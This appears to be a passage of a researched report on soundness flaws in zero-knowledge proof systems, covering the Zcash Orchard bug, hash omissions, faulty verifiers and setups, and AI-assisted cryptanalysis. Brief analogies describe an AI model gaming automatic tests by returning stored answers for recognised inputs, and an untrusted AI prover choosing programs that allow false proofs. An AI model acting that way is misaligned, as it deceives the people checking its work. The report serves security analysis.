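| Integration (the application around the proof) | 13 (9%) | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Frontend (the compiler that produces the equations) | 6 (4%) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
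| Total | 141 | 124 (88%) | 14 (10%) | 3 (2%) |

The paper's text gives the circuit figures as 95 and 4 instead of 94 and 5. By either count, nearly all the circuit flaws let a prover get a false claim accepted, and 95 of the 99 were under-constrained circuits.

The most common cause, with 34 cases, was a wrong translation of the program's logic into equations. Circuits lack many of the types and operations that programmers normally use, so developers have to rebuild them. Developers also sometimes drop an equation to save proving time and miss a rare case. In another 25 cases, nothing restricted the inputs to a reusable piece of circuit, often because its developer expected users to restrict them. In 14 cases, the code computed a value correctly but no equation tied the trace to it, as with the forgotten inverse. Nine cases came from reusing a circuit in a setting it did not suit.

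Eight more came from the arithmetic of finite fields. Suppose a circuit that works modulo 97 splits a number into seven bits to compare it with 50. Seven bits can represent any number up to 127, so the prover can write 5 as either 5 or 102, which equals 5 modulo 97. Because 102 is greater than 50 and 5 is not, the prover can choose the result of the comparison.

These shares describe reported flaws, which may differ from the flaws that exist. Chaliasos and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may favour flaws that are easier to detect, and that many of the reports came without a working exploit. Soundness flaws may also make up such a large share because they cause no errors for honest users, so more of them remain until an audit. Completeness flaws make honest users' proofs fail, so developers probably notice and fix most of them earlier.

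### The missing equation in Orchard

Zcash keeps private money in *shielded pools*, which hide who pays whom and how much. The Orchard pool opened on 31 May 2022 and at its height held nearly 88% of all shielded coins, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026).

Money in Orchard is held as *notes*, each belonging to an address. To spend a note, its owner publishes a number called a *nullifier*, and the network rejects any nullifier that has already been published. Nobody can tell from a nullifier which note it belongs to, so the circuit has to ensure that each note has only one possible nullifier. Otherwise, the owner could spend the same note repeatedly.

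The nullifier depends on a secret number, the nullifier key. The circuit makes the spender derive a second number, the viewing key, from the nullifier key, and then checks the viewing key against the note's address. The address corresponds to two points on an elliptic curve, and the second must equal the first multiplied by the viewing key. A false nullifier key produces a false viewing key, so the multiplication should give the wrong point.

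We can imitate this with ordinary multiplication modulo 97. Let the first point be 5 and the true viewing key 7, so the second point is 35. A false viewing key of 11 gives 5 × 11 = 55, so the circuit should reject it. But if the spender can secretly replace the 5 with 12, the false key passes the check, because 12 × 11 = 132, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 97.

Orchard's circuit allowed this kind of replacement. It did the multiplication in many small steps, roughly one for each binary digit of the viewing key, and most of the steps had their own copy of the first point in the trace. An equation required these copies to equal one another, but none required them to equal the point in the address. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) traces the mistake to two lines of code that used an instruction that only writes a value into the trace, instead of one that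 also adds an equation requiring the value to equal its source. The eventual repair added that equation, called a *copy constraint*, for the first copy only, and the existing equation forces the other copies to match it.

OSV's security advisory *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) describes two ways to exploit the flaw. An owner could spend one note many times by choosing a new false nullifier key each time, which would create counterfeit money inside the pool. Someone who knew the contents of another person's note could also steal it, because the same check ties the note to the key that authorises spending. For example, a thief who broke into the software wallet on a victim's computer could take money even if its spending key was on a separate hardware device. OSV's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

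### Why ordinary tests could not reveal it

zkSecurity (2026), a company that audits cryptographic code, reviewed the repaired circuit in June 2026 and explained why mistakes of this type are so hard to notice. An honest prover always makes the two values agree, even if no equation forces it to. The usual test runs the prover's software on some inputs and confirms that the verifier accepts the proof. Orchard's software always wrote the correct point into the trace, so such a test would pass with or without the missing equation, however many inputs the developers tried.

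zkSecurity found a similar gap in another part of the same library. A developer could pass one secret number to two multiplications, expecting both to use it, and the circuit would accept a proof in which one used 5 and the other used 11. Orchard does not rely on the two being equal, so this gap did not affect it, but another application might.

A tester looking for such gaps has to act as a dishonest prover, and random cheating is unlikely to be enough. Chaliasos and colleagues suggest tools that feed the verifier slightly incorrect traces. In Orchard, changing one copy of the point would have broken the rule that the copies must match. Changing all of them to the same random point would have made the multiplication give the wrong result. The verifier would have rejected both traces, and the tester might have wrongly concluded that the circuit was sound. A false trace passed only if the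 prover chose a false key and then calculated the point that would compensate for it.

A check on AI output can mislead its developers in the same way if they test it only on cooperative models. Suppose a company accepts any model-written program that passes a set of automatic tests. In a trial with a model that makes an honest attempt at each task, 99% of the accepted programs work. That figure depends on the model as much as on the tests. A model that aimed only to pass could write programs that recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. Those programs would be accepted, and the trial would have given no warning because the cooperative model never wrote one. This may happen without any intention to deceive, since training that rewards a model for passing the tests could favour such programs.

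The company could also try its tests on models it has told to cheat, which is more informative but only reveals the ways of cheating those models find. Orchard's reviewers at least could compare the circuit with a written specification of which point the multiplication should use. For many tasks people give to AI systems, nobody has described a correct result in comparable detail.

### Discovery and repair

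In April 2026 Shielded Labs, one of several organisations that develop Zcash, hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby to look for flaws in the protocol. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and Hornby used it in a targeted review of the Orchard circuit. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby found the flaw the next day. With the model's help, Hornby also wrote a complete exploit, which produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a local test network.

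Expert reviewers had missed the flaw for four years despite several audits. BlockSec adds that runs with older AI models had missed it too, and credits the discovery to Hornby's knowledge of Zcash and the model's ability to check many individual equations. We can't tell from one success how much each contributed. But the timing suggests the new model made a difference, because Hornby had been searching with AI tools since April.

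Hornby reported the flaw to engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL) shortly before midnight on 29 May. Repairing the circuit would change the key that every computer on the network uses to check Orchard proofs, so all of them would need new software. As a stopgap, the developers released an update that rejected every transaction involving Orchard. Live Bitcoin News' *Zcash Emergency Upgrade Fixes Critical Bug as ZEC Eyes 610 Breakout* reports that private coordination with miners and exchanges began on the evening of 31 May, and that a first attempt to activate the update ran into difficulties.

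According to OSV, the update took effect at about 21:30 US Mountain time on 1 June, which was 2 June in UTC. Just over a day later, on 3 June, an upgrade called NU6.2 reopened Orchard with the corrected circuit. The public disclosure followed on 4 June. The price of ZEC, Zcash's currency, then fell by more than 40% according to BlockSec, and more than 50% according to The Block.

### Whether anyone used the flaw

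Examining the blockchain cannot rule out that someone used the flaw before June 2026. An attacker only had to put chosen values into the private part of the trace, which the proof hides, and a nullifier from a second spending looks like any other. OSV notes that analysts can look for suspicious patterns, such as money that multiplies and then flows back together, but that ordinary private payments vary too much for the results to be conclusive.

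Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw before its discovery, because they believe few people had both the ability and the opportunity. They argue that the flaw had escaped many of the world's best cryptographers, and that Hornby is among the most skilled people in this work and had AI tools available only to security researchers. They also say the developers fixed the flaw within days of its discovery.

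This argument is reasonable, but it is based on who could have found the flaw and includes no evidence from the pool itself. The quick repair shortened only the last few days of a four-year exposure. Anyone who had found the flaw earlier would have had good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of earlier reports is little evidence that nobody did. Wilcox and colleagues themselves say that users should not have to rely on their assessment or anyone else's.

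Some users who replied to the disclosure were not reassured. One wrote that nobody could prove the pool's integrity, and that next time a hostile hacker with a newer model might find a flaw first. Another asked who would compensate honest holders if counterfeits turned up. A third believed that no counterfeits existed but thought the lasting damage was knowing that more such flaws might exist. This user pointed out that wealthy people who lose money through a bank's mistake can make a claim against the bank, and that Zcash has no equivalent.

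### The turnstile and the move to Ironwood

Zcash has a second safeguard, called *turnstile accounting*, which still works when the circuit is faulty because it only adds and subtracts public numbers. Payments within a shielded pool are private, but the amounts that enter and leave the pool are public, so every computer on the network can track the pool's balance. According to the Zcash Foundation, the network must reject any block that would make a pool's balance negative.

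The turnstile limits the damage but cannot identify counterfeits. Suppose honest users have put 100 ZEC into a pool and an attacker creates another 40 inside it. If the attacker withdraws the 40 first, the balance falls to 60, which the rule allows. Honest users can then withdraw 60, and the network refuses the remaining 40. Withdrawals never exceed deposits, so the currency as a whole keeps its value, but the last users to leave lose their money. BlockSec notes that an attacker could also have taken counterfeits out in small amounts over the years without reaching the limit.

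Wilcox and colleagues proposed settling how much money really exists by opening a new pool and making all of Orchard's coins pass through the turnstile. The new pool, Ironwood, opened on 28 July 2026, two months after Hornby's discovery. It reuses the corrected circuit, which developers have since formally verified, but has its own balance and list of nullifiers. Orchard no longer accepts deposits.

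ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* says that any counterfeit coins would be stranded in the old pool while genuine coins move across. This is true of the total, but a particular fake coin may get out and leave a genuine one stranded, because the rule counts coins without distinguishing real from fake. A user who replied to the disclosure had raised this objection before Ironwood existed, arguing that a fast attacker could move fake coins out ahead of the real ones.

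Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC at the time of the upgrade, worth roughly $1.7 billion, according to Galaxy Research, part of the financial company Galaxy Digital. Two days later, about 11% of it had left. Galaxy Research points out that holders have a reason to hurry, because any shortfall would fall on whoever leaves last, and a reason to wait, because those who move early have fewer other users to hide among.

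Orchard could empty without reaching the limit even if someone has used the flaw, so Galaxy Research goes too far in suggesting that this outcome would prove nobody ever did. In *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?*, ZODL expects that some owners have lost their keys, so their coins can never leave. If owners have lost the keys to 50,000 ZEC, an attacker could withdraw 50,000 counterfeit ZEC in their place, and the network would never have to reject an honest user's withdrawal. Theft would leave no shortfall either, because a thief takes an existing note without creating a new one.

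## Verifiers and deployments that accepted false proofs

The verifier is a program, so it can contain mistakes even when the circuit is complete. Somebody also has to generate its keys and connect it to the code that pays out money. Researchers have found serious mistakes in all three places. The flaws in zkVMs have caused no known thefts, but thieves have taken about $10 million through faulty keys and faulty code around the verifier.

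### When the hash leaves something out

The Fiat–Shamir transform uses a hash to generate the verifier's challenges. If the hash input omits a value that the verifier uses, a dishonest prover can compute the challenge first and choose that value afterwards.

The sumcheck example, where the true sum was 12 modulo 97, shows how this lets a false claim pass. The honest prover's first polynomial was 8*X*³ + 2*X* + 1. To shorten proofs, many systems have the prover leave out one coefficient, which the verifier can work out from the claimed sum because the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 must add up to that sum. The honest prover would send 8, 0 and 1 (the coefficients of *X*³ and *X*², and the constant), and the verifier would work out that the coefficient of *X* is 2.

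Suppose the developers hash these three numbers but forget the claimed sum. A dishonest prover sends 8, 0 and 5, computes the hash, and learns that the question will be 2. The true polynomial equals 69 at 2, and so does the prover's polynomial if its missing coefficient is 0, since 8 · 2³ + 5 = 69. The prover then claims a sum of 18, which makes the verifier compute the missing coefficient as 0, because 8*X*³ + 5 is 5 at 0 and 13 at 1. From then on the prover can answer honestly, and the verifier will accept that the sum is 18.

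This attack works in a field of any size because the prover solves an equation instead of relying on a lucky question. In the example, the prover has to accept whatever false sum the equation gives. Real proofs contain many more values, so an attacker can often choose the false result and solve for another value.

In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed this mistake in several independent proof libraries and named it Frozen Heart. *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), a report by the security company OtterSec, described it in six more systems.

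| System | What the hash left out | Reported | Repaired | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed sums in its sumchecks | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | under a week |
| Nexus | Totals used to compare its components | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 | under a week |
| Cairo-M | The program's inputs, outputs and final state | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 | under a week |
| Ceno | Summaries of memory reads, writes and lookups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 | about four months |
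| Expander | Public inputs | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 | about three months |
| Binius64 | The program's inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | under a week |

Each fix took only one or two lines of code. Ceno's fix came two days after OtterSec published its findings. To show how serious the flaws were, OtterSec invited readers to use two of them to "prove" that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

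A zkVM like Nexus splits a run among components such as the processor and the memory. If the processor reads a 5 from memory, its part of the proof records the read, and the memory's part records that it supplied a 5. Each component reports a total, and the totals add up to zero if all the records match. A prover who can choose even one total after learning the verifier's questions can make it cancel out a false record. GitLab's *sp1 has insufficient observation of cumulative sum* (2024) reports that SP1, Succinct's zkVM, had left a similar total out of its hash. The same kind of omission appeared in Starknet's proof system in 2026.

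OtterSec gives four reasons why separate teams keep making this mistake:

- Academic papers usually describe a proof as a live exchange and don't specify what to hash. In a live exchange, the prover cannot change a value it has already sent, so the papers' security proofs have no need to discuss the problem.
- Modern zkVMs consist of many modules, and the developers of each may assume that another module hashes the value.
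- Hashing takes time, and developers under pressure to make their systems faster leave out values that seem harmless.
- Tests use honest provers, whose proofs pass whether or not the hash is complete.

Orchard's tests missed its flaw for the last of these reasons, and random changes to a proof are unlikely to help here either.

Developers can reduce the risk by writing software that automatically hashes each part of a proof as the verifier reads it. Binius64 was largely built this way and still had the flaw, because the verifier received the program's inputs and outputs separately from the proof.

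Even a complete hash does not help if the verifier uses a number without checking it. PlonK proofs rely on *selectors*, values that determine the equation that applies at each step of the computation. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) reports that the verifier of Dusk, a blockchain whose currency was worth about $60 million, took four of these values from the prover without checking them against its own key. A dishonest prover could bypass every equation in the circuit and create unlimited coins.

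### Repeated flaws in SP1

In early 2025, LambdaClass, 3MI Labs and Aligned found a way to forge SP1 proofs. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* explains that the forgery combined two flaws. SP1 tied a program's public output to its run only in the final steps, so if a run stopped early, the prover could attach any output. A separate flag was supposed to show that the run had finished, but one stage of the verifier accepted the flag without checking it.

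LambdaClass used the flaws to prove that 42 is a prime number. It also produced a false proof that it knew the secret key to the address that received the first Bitcoin reward. Such a proof would be very valuable to anyone who could use it to claim ownership. The programs themselves were correct and unchanged, and only the prover's software was malicious.

According to GitLab, auditors had reviewed the code with the faulty flag for version 3.0.0, and Succinct independently found the flaw while preparing version 4.0.0. Version 4.0.0 fixed that flaw and a third one, which involved a library called Plonky3. The rollup Scroll also depends on Plonky3, and the Scroll Security Council describes an emergency upgrade after the library's developers found two bugs in it. A shared library saves developers from writing difficult code themselves, but one mistake in it can affect systems that seem unrelated.

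Succinct had told its customers about the 2025 flaws privately. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that LambdaClass went public because it thought Succinct was not treating the matter urgently enough. Private warnings give customers time to repair their systems before attackers learn of a flaw. But they may not reach everyone affected, because anyone can run open-source software without telling its developer.

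OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) describes another flaw, from April 2026, that let a prover build a combined proof from a partial proof that SP1's ordinary verifier would have rejected. In October, Succinct disclosed that a proof could state the wrong dimensions for a table of numbers, so that different stages of the verifier read different inputs. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that the only affected deployment Succinct identified was its own proving network, which accepted proofs from outside provers. Applications that verified only Groth16 or PlonK proofs were safe.

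Succinct publishes SP1's flaws and pays people to find them, so this long list does not show that SP1 is less secure than its competitors. A system with a shorter list may have had less scrutiny.

### An audited system changes

*Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) reports a flaw that allowed forged proofs in Starknet, a rollup that held about $400 million in July 2026. The hash omitted one component's total, as in Nexus. Starknet's developer, StarkWare, had taken more precautions than most, having hired zkSecurity to audit the proof system in 2025 and formally verified some of its circuits.

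Sun originally wrote that the audit had missed the flaw, but according to a correction in August, the version that zkSecurity audited was sound. Developers introduced the flaw in June 2026, about eleven months after the audit, when they reorganised the code and removed both the hashing of the total and a check that the audit had relied on. Sun's company reported the flaw to StarkWare on 5 June, so it had been in the code for a few days at most.

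The verifier for one version of Scroll's software had a different kind of flaw. It did not firmly tie a proof to its public inputs, so an attacker could have reused a valid proof with new inputs to make Ethereum accept false balances and withdrawals. EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026) reports that Scroll learned of the flaw on 3 November 2026 and installed a repaired verifier on 10 November. Scroll checked all 748 batches finalized while the faulty verifier was in use and found that each had an ordinary proof.

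### The setup step that two projects skipped

In February 2026 a thief emptied Veil Cash, a service on the blockchain Base that copied the design of Tornado Cash. Veil Cash used Groth16 but had skipped the last step of its trusted setup. A few days later, FoomCash, a lottery on Base and Ethereum, was found to have made the same mistake.

The setup has two phases. The first produces numbers that many circuits can share. The second produces keys for one circuit, and its contributors multiply one value in those keys by secret random numbers. Until someone contributes, the standard software sets that value equal to another as a placeholder. Neither project's developers contributed, so the two values were still equal in the keys they published.

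zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains why this destroys soundness. The verifier combines several terms, including one that depends on the public inputs, such as the details of a withdrawal, and another that depends on a part of the proof. The two values should keep these terms separate. If the values are equal, a prover can use one term to cancel the other, and the verifier will accept a withdrawal with no deposit behind it.

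Anyone who understood the published keys could have forged proofs for Veil or Foom without knowing any contributor's secret. Developers could have found the mistake by comparing two numbers, but zkSecurity notes that auditors often review a project's circuits without seeing how the project deploys them. Foom had offered a reward for breaking its system since June 2025, and about eight months passed before anyone claimed to have broken it.

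Veil's loss was small, probably 2.9 ETH. zkSecurity's summary gives 5 ETH, but its detailed account describes 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ETH each, and that total matches the figure of about $5,000 in zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress*.

Foom's case is less clear because accounts of it differ. zkSecurity says that one of its researchers took the money on Base to protect it, and that an anonymous rescuer did the same on Ethereum. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) calls the events an attack. *The Foom Cash Exploit*, by a blogger named ohmygod, describes an attack from which rescuers recovered most of the money.

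| Account | Taken on Base | Taken on Ethereum | Total | Recovered or rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkSecurity | about $500,000 | not stated | $1.4 million to $1.5 million | all of it |
| QuillAudits | $316,000 | over $1.3 million | about $1.6 million | not stated |
| ohmygod | not stated | not stated | $2.26 million | $1.84 million |

zkSecurity has the most direct knowledge of what happened on Base, though it also has an interest in how people see its researcher's actions. The blogger's account is the weakest. It dates the attack to 2 March, but Rekt's *Default Settings* says that Foom had already published an analysis by 1 March. Rekt, a website that covers cryptocurrency thefts, also disputes Foom's description of the events as an "elite white-hat response". A rescue and a theft look the same on a blockchain until the person who took the money returns it, and rescuers may keep part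 of it as a reward.

zkSecurity calls Veil the first known malicious exploit of a live system of this kind, and wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet stolen a million dollars this way. A theft from the rollup ZKSwap may contradict both statements. Blockaid's *How ZKSWap’s $5M Exploit Could’ve Been Prevented with Onchain Monitoring* describes how an attacker submitted false proofs through an emergency exit, which was meant to let users recover their money if the rollup's operator disappeared. The attacker took about $5 million.

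### Valid proofs and the wrong payments

A verifier can work correctly and still fail to protect money if the rest of the system acts on something the proof did not cover. Aztec Connect, a rollup for private transactions, lost more than $2 million this way on 14 June 2026.

A batch of transactions in Aztec Connect included a count of how many were real. Nothing forced the proof and the code that made payments on Ethereum to interpret this count in the same way. The verifier correctly accepted the proof, but according to BlockSec, the payment code processed a different set of transactions from the one the proof covered. Blockaid reports that the attacker submitted 14 batches in one transaction and took about $2.19 million. BlockSec puts the loss at $2.15 million.

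Checks on AI work can have the same gap. Suppose a company tests a program that a model wrote, but its installation software then fetches a different version. Even excellent tests would not apply to the version the company runs. Reviewers would have to confirm that the company installed exactly the same file it tested.

Someone targeted the flaw in Aztec Connect again the next day. Within four days of the first theft, an attacker took about $2.17 million from an older Aztec payment product, according to The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product*. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* attributes this theft to a similar mismatch, which the attacker reached through the product's emergency exit.

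zkLink Nova lost money in October 2026. Whale Alert's *zkLink Nova bridge exploit enables unauthorized withdrawals of about $779,000* (2026) reports that the attacker used a forged *batch root*, a short hash that represents a whole batch of results. Fernandez (2026), in *zkLink Nova, una prueba forjada vacía su puente en Ethereum*, gives a range of $779,000 to $786,000 and writes that the cryptography held while the system's accounting failed. The theft took a single transaction, but the disruption lasted much longer. On 27 November, users could withdraw to five other blockchains but still not to four others, including Ethereum, according to EconoTimes' *zkLink Reopens Five Nova Withdrawal Routes After Contract Attack* (2026).

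### What else protected the money

Some systems with serious flaws lost no money, partly because a false proof alone was not enough to take it. Their operators had limited who could submit proofs or kept the power to intervene, but both protections require users to trust someone again.

| System | Further protection | Outcome | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starknet, June 2026 | Only approved provers | No user money at risk, according to Sun | The approved prover |
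| Scroll, November 2026 | Approved provers, unless no batch becomes final for seven days | No misuse, according to Scroll | The approved prover |
| ZKsync, 2026 | A three-hour delay, freezes and emergency upgrades | No known misuse | People who check results, and a council |
| zkLink Nova, October 2026 | A pause after the attack | About $780,000 taken | The operators |
| Foom, early 2026 | Outsiders who took the money first | Disputed | The outsiders |
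| Veil, February 2026 | None | Whole pool taken | Nobody |
| Aztec Connect, June 2026 | None | About $2.2 million taken | Nobody |

The comparison suggests that these protections help, but the evidence is limited. As far as anyone knows, researchers found the flaws in Starknet and Scroll before an attacker did, so nobody tested whether the protections would have worked. These systems also had active developers and rewards for reporting flaws, which may have helped just as much.

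Allowing only approved provers is the simplest protection, and it works even against undiscovered flaws. Avail, a company that used SP1, told Blockworks that this restriction kept its system safe from the 2025 flaws. Scroll had benefited from the same restriction earlier. Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-04-25* (2025) describes a flaw that an attacker could have used only if the rollup's prover conspired with the operator that orders its transactions.

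But if the verifier is faulty and only one company may submit proofs, users depend on that company to be honest and to keep hackers out. Restricting who may submit proofs would also do little for someone checking the work of an untrusted AI system, because that system would still be an approved prover.

An approved prover can also stop working, which would trap users' money. Scroll therefore opens an alternative route if no batch becomes final for seven days. In November 2026, that route would have let an attacker use the flaw without the approved role. ZKSwap and Aztec's older product had emergency exits for the same reason, and thieves used both. An emergency exit has to work without the operator's approval, so it needs a verifier at least as reliable as the normal one. The exit probably gets less testing because people rarely use it.

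ZKsync, a group of connected rollups, waits at least three hours after a batch reaches Ethereum before making it final, according to its *Incident Report* on a flaw in its proof system. This delay works like an optimistic rollup's challenge window, but someone who reruns the transactions and finds a false result may have only three hours to reach people who can act. A delay would have helped less with Orchard because outsiders cannot rerun transactions whose contents are secret.

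ZKsync's council can freeze the system for between 12 hours and 7 days while developers prepare a repair. ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists five security patches that an emergency board approved without the usual vote. Solana's developers had a similar option in June 2025, when zkSecurity (2025) found a flaw that could have let attackers manipulate private token transfers. The developers paused and disabled the affected parts, which stopped the danger but left users without the feature.

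Emergency repairs often have to be secret. Scroll (2026) prepared one in a private copy of its code and published it only after installing it, because publishing it earlier would have shown attackers where to look. Users therefore had to accept the new verifier before they could inspect it. A council with the power to replace a verifier quickly could also install one that accepts false proofs.

The council can even approve a batch that has no proof. A second *Incident Report* from ZKsync describes a software fault that left one batch impossible to prove in May 2026. The council could have cancelled the batch, but it reviewed the batch by hand and approved it because the fault had not corrupted any stored data. This was probably the least disruptive choice, but it meant that users relied on a small group of people instead of a proof for that batch.

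It therefore matters who holds these powers. L2BEAT, a website that rates rollups, records that on 1 June 2026 one rollup replaced its independent council with a four-member group run by the rollup's own team. Upgrades used to need approval from nine of the council's twelve members and now need approval from three of the group's four, which is the same proportion but six fewer people.

Aztec Connect's developers, by contrast, retired the product in March 2023 and gave up the keys that would have let them change it, as Halborn, a security company, explains. The developers could then no longer steal users' money or be forced to freeze it, but they also could no longer fix the flaw. When the theft began three years later, Aztec Labs could neither pause nor upgrade the contract, according to its statement in Coin Insider.

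Tornado Cash is in the same position with far more money. Nobody can change its contracts, and White's *Assume it's cooked* reports that they held about $491 million when Ethereum Foundation researchers warned that the elliptic curve behind its proofs was no longer safe. The researchers could only advise users to withdraw.

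## Cryptographic assumptions and a more capable prover

Even if Tornado Cash's circuit, keys and verifier contain no mistakes, someone may still be able to forge its proofs. Like nearly all succinct proofs in use, they are secure only while a certain mathematical problem is too hard for the prover to solve. In 2026 AI models began to find better attacks on cryptography. This is a problem for anyone checking the work of a prover better at mathematics than they are.

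### Proofs and arguments

Cryptographers call a protocol a *proof* if even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. They call it an *argument* if that limit applies only to provers that cannot carry out more than a certain number of steps, say 2<sup>128</sup>.

Sumcheck with a live verifier is a proof in this strict sense. A cheating prover escapes detection only if the verifier's random number falls on one of the few points where two different polynomials agree. More computing power does not create more of these points or reveal the number in advance. Freivalds' check is a proof for similar reasons.

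Groth16 is an argument, which means it is secure only against provers with limited computing power. A 128-byte proof can take at most 2<sup>1024</sup> values, and some of them pass for false claims. A prover could construct one by working out the setup's secret from the published keys. A small version of this problem is to find which power of 5 equals 8 modulo 97, and trying each exponent in turn quickly gives 6. On Tornado Cash's elliptic curve, the secret has about 2<sup>254</sup> possible values, and the best known general method for finding it takes about 2<sup>127</sup> steps, though nobody has proved that there is no faster one.

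Hash-based commitments are secure only if the prover cannot find two inputs with the same hash. With 256-bit hashes, finding a pair by trial and error takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, but a faster method might exist.

The table lists the assumptions of each proof system. Applications add their own; Tornado Cash, for example, also uses a hash function for its list of deposits.

| System | Elliptic curves | Hash-based commitments | Fiat–Shamir | Conjecture about codes |
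|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' check or sumcheck with a live verifier | no | no | no | no |
| Groth16 (Tornado Cash, Veil Cash) | yes, with pairings | no | no | no |
| PlonK (Dusk) | yes, with pairings | no | yes | no |
| Zcash's Orchard | yes, without pairings | no | yes | no |
| Hash-based proofs using FRI (Starknet) | no | yes | yes | often |
| Hash-based proofs compressed with Groth16 (Polygon Hermez) | yes, with pairings | yes | yes | often |

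A forger needs only one of a system's assumptions to fail, so the combined systems in the last row are the most exposed.

### The idealised hash behind Fiat–Shamir

The usual security analysis of the Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the hash function with a *random oracle*, an imaginary function that gives a fresh random answer to every new input. *State of the Art Report* notes that no such function exists, and that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. For years the known examples were artificial protocols that researchers designed to fail.

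In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found an example in a standard protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (GKR), which checks a circuit layer by layer. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) reports that they showed how to construct, for any hash function, a circuit for which the transformed protocol accepts a false statement. The problem remains even when developers hash everything correctly, because a real hash function, unlike a random oracle, is a program that someone can design a circuit around.

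A developer who writes a circuit for an ordinary purpose is very unlikely to accidentally create one for which false proofs exist. The result is more worrying when the prover also supplies the program. If a company let an untrusted AI system write a program and then prove that the program had been run, the system could choose one that allows false proofs.

Even with a perfect hash function, the guarantee weakens as the prover computes more hashes. *How hard are verifiable delay functions?* (2022) shows that if a protocol has *k* rounds and the prover computes *q* hashes, the chance of a successful forgery is at most *q*<sup>*k*</sup> times the soundness error with a live verifier. For the three-round sumcheck over a field of 2<sup>128</sup> elements, the error with a live verifier was 5/2<sup>128</sup>. If the prover computes 2<sup>40</sup> hashes, about a trillion, the bound rises to 5/2<sup>8</sup>,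 or about 2%. This bound is too pessimistic for sumcheck. A closer analysis replaces the factor of *q*³ with about *q*, which lowers the bound to about 5/2<sup>88</sup>.

### Conjectures about error-correcting codes

A hash-based verifier reads random entries of the prover's encoding to test whether it comes from a polynomial of limited degree. Designers must know how likely each read is to miss a bad encoding. Mathematicians have proved that this chance is at most about 1/2 when the encoding is four times as long as the data, but many designers relied on a conjecture that it is only about 1/4.

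Fifty reads give an error of 2<sup>−100</sup> if the conjecture holds, but the proved bound is only 2<sup>−50</sup>. A developer who wants 100 bits of proved security needs twice as many reads, which makes the proof nearly twice as long.

In late 2025 researchers disproved the strongest form of the conjecture. Kadianakis, writing for the Ethereum Foundation that December, warned that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. The disproof did not provide a way to forge proofs, and weaker forms of the conjecture could still be true. But the Foundation decided to count only proved security, and asked zkVM developers to reach 100 bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of the year.

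### AI models as codebreakers

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that, after 60 hours of work, the model Claude Mythos Preview had improved on the best known attack, effectively halving HAWK's key strength.

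Halving a scheme's security from 128 bits to 64 cuts an attack from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>, and in 2020 nearly 2<sup>64</sup> hashes cost about $45,000. However, nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that is becoming a standard. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would in theory restore its strength, but would also make it less efficient, and efficiency was its main appeal.

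Language models have also succeeded against schemes other than HAWK. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a test of five models on 191 tasks. The models broke 65% to 86% of the schemes that people already knew how to break. Each also broke 6 to 12 full-strength schemes that had no known practical attack. One model's work exposed an error in a published security proof.

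On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies traced the weaknesses to the underlying mathematics, so the flaws existed before any model found them. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the public faces no immediate threat and the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected, and they plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

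Others have tried to guess which algorithms the companies meant. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several reactions to a government warning issued three days earlier. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The companies have confirmed neither view. If Valsorda is right, trusted hardware would be affected too, because Intel signs its attestation reports using one of those curves.

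### The warning about BN254

On 6 December, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation warned that people should treat BN254, the curve behind Tornado Cash's proofs, as insecure even against ordinary computers. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports that rollups, bridges and other applications on several blockchains also rely on it. Abrams's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026) reports the Foundation's advice that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

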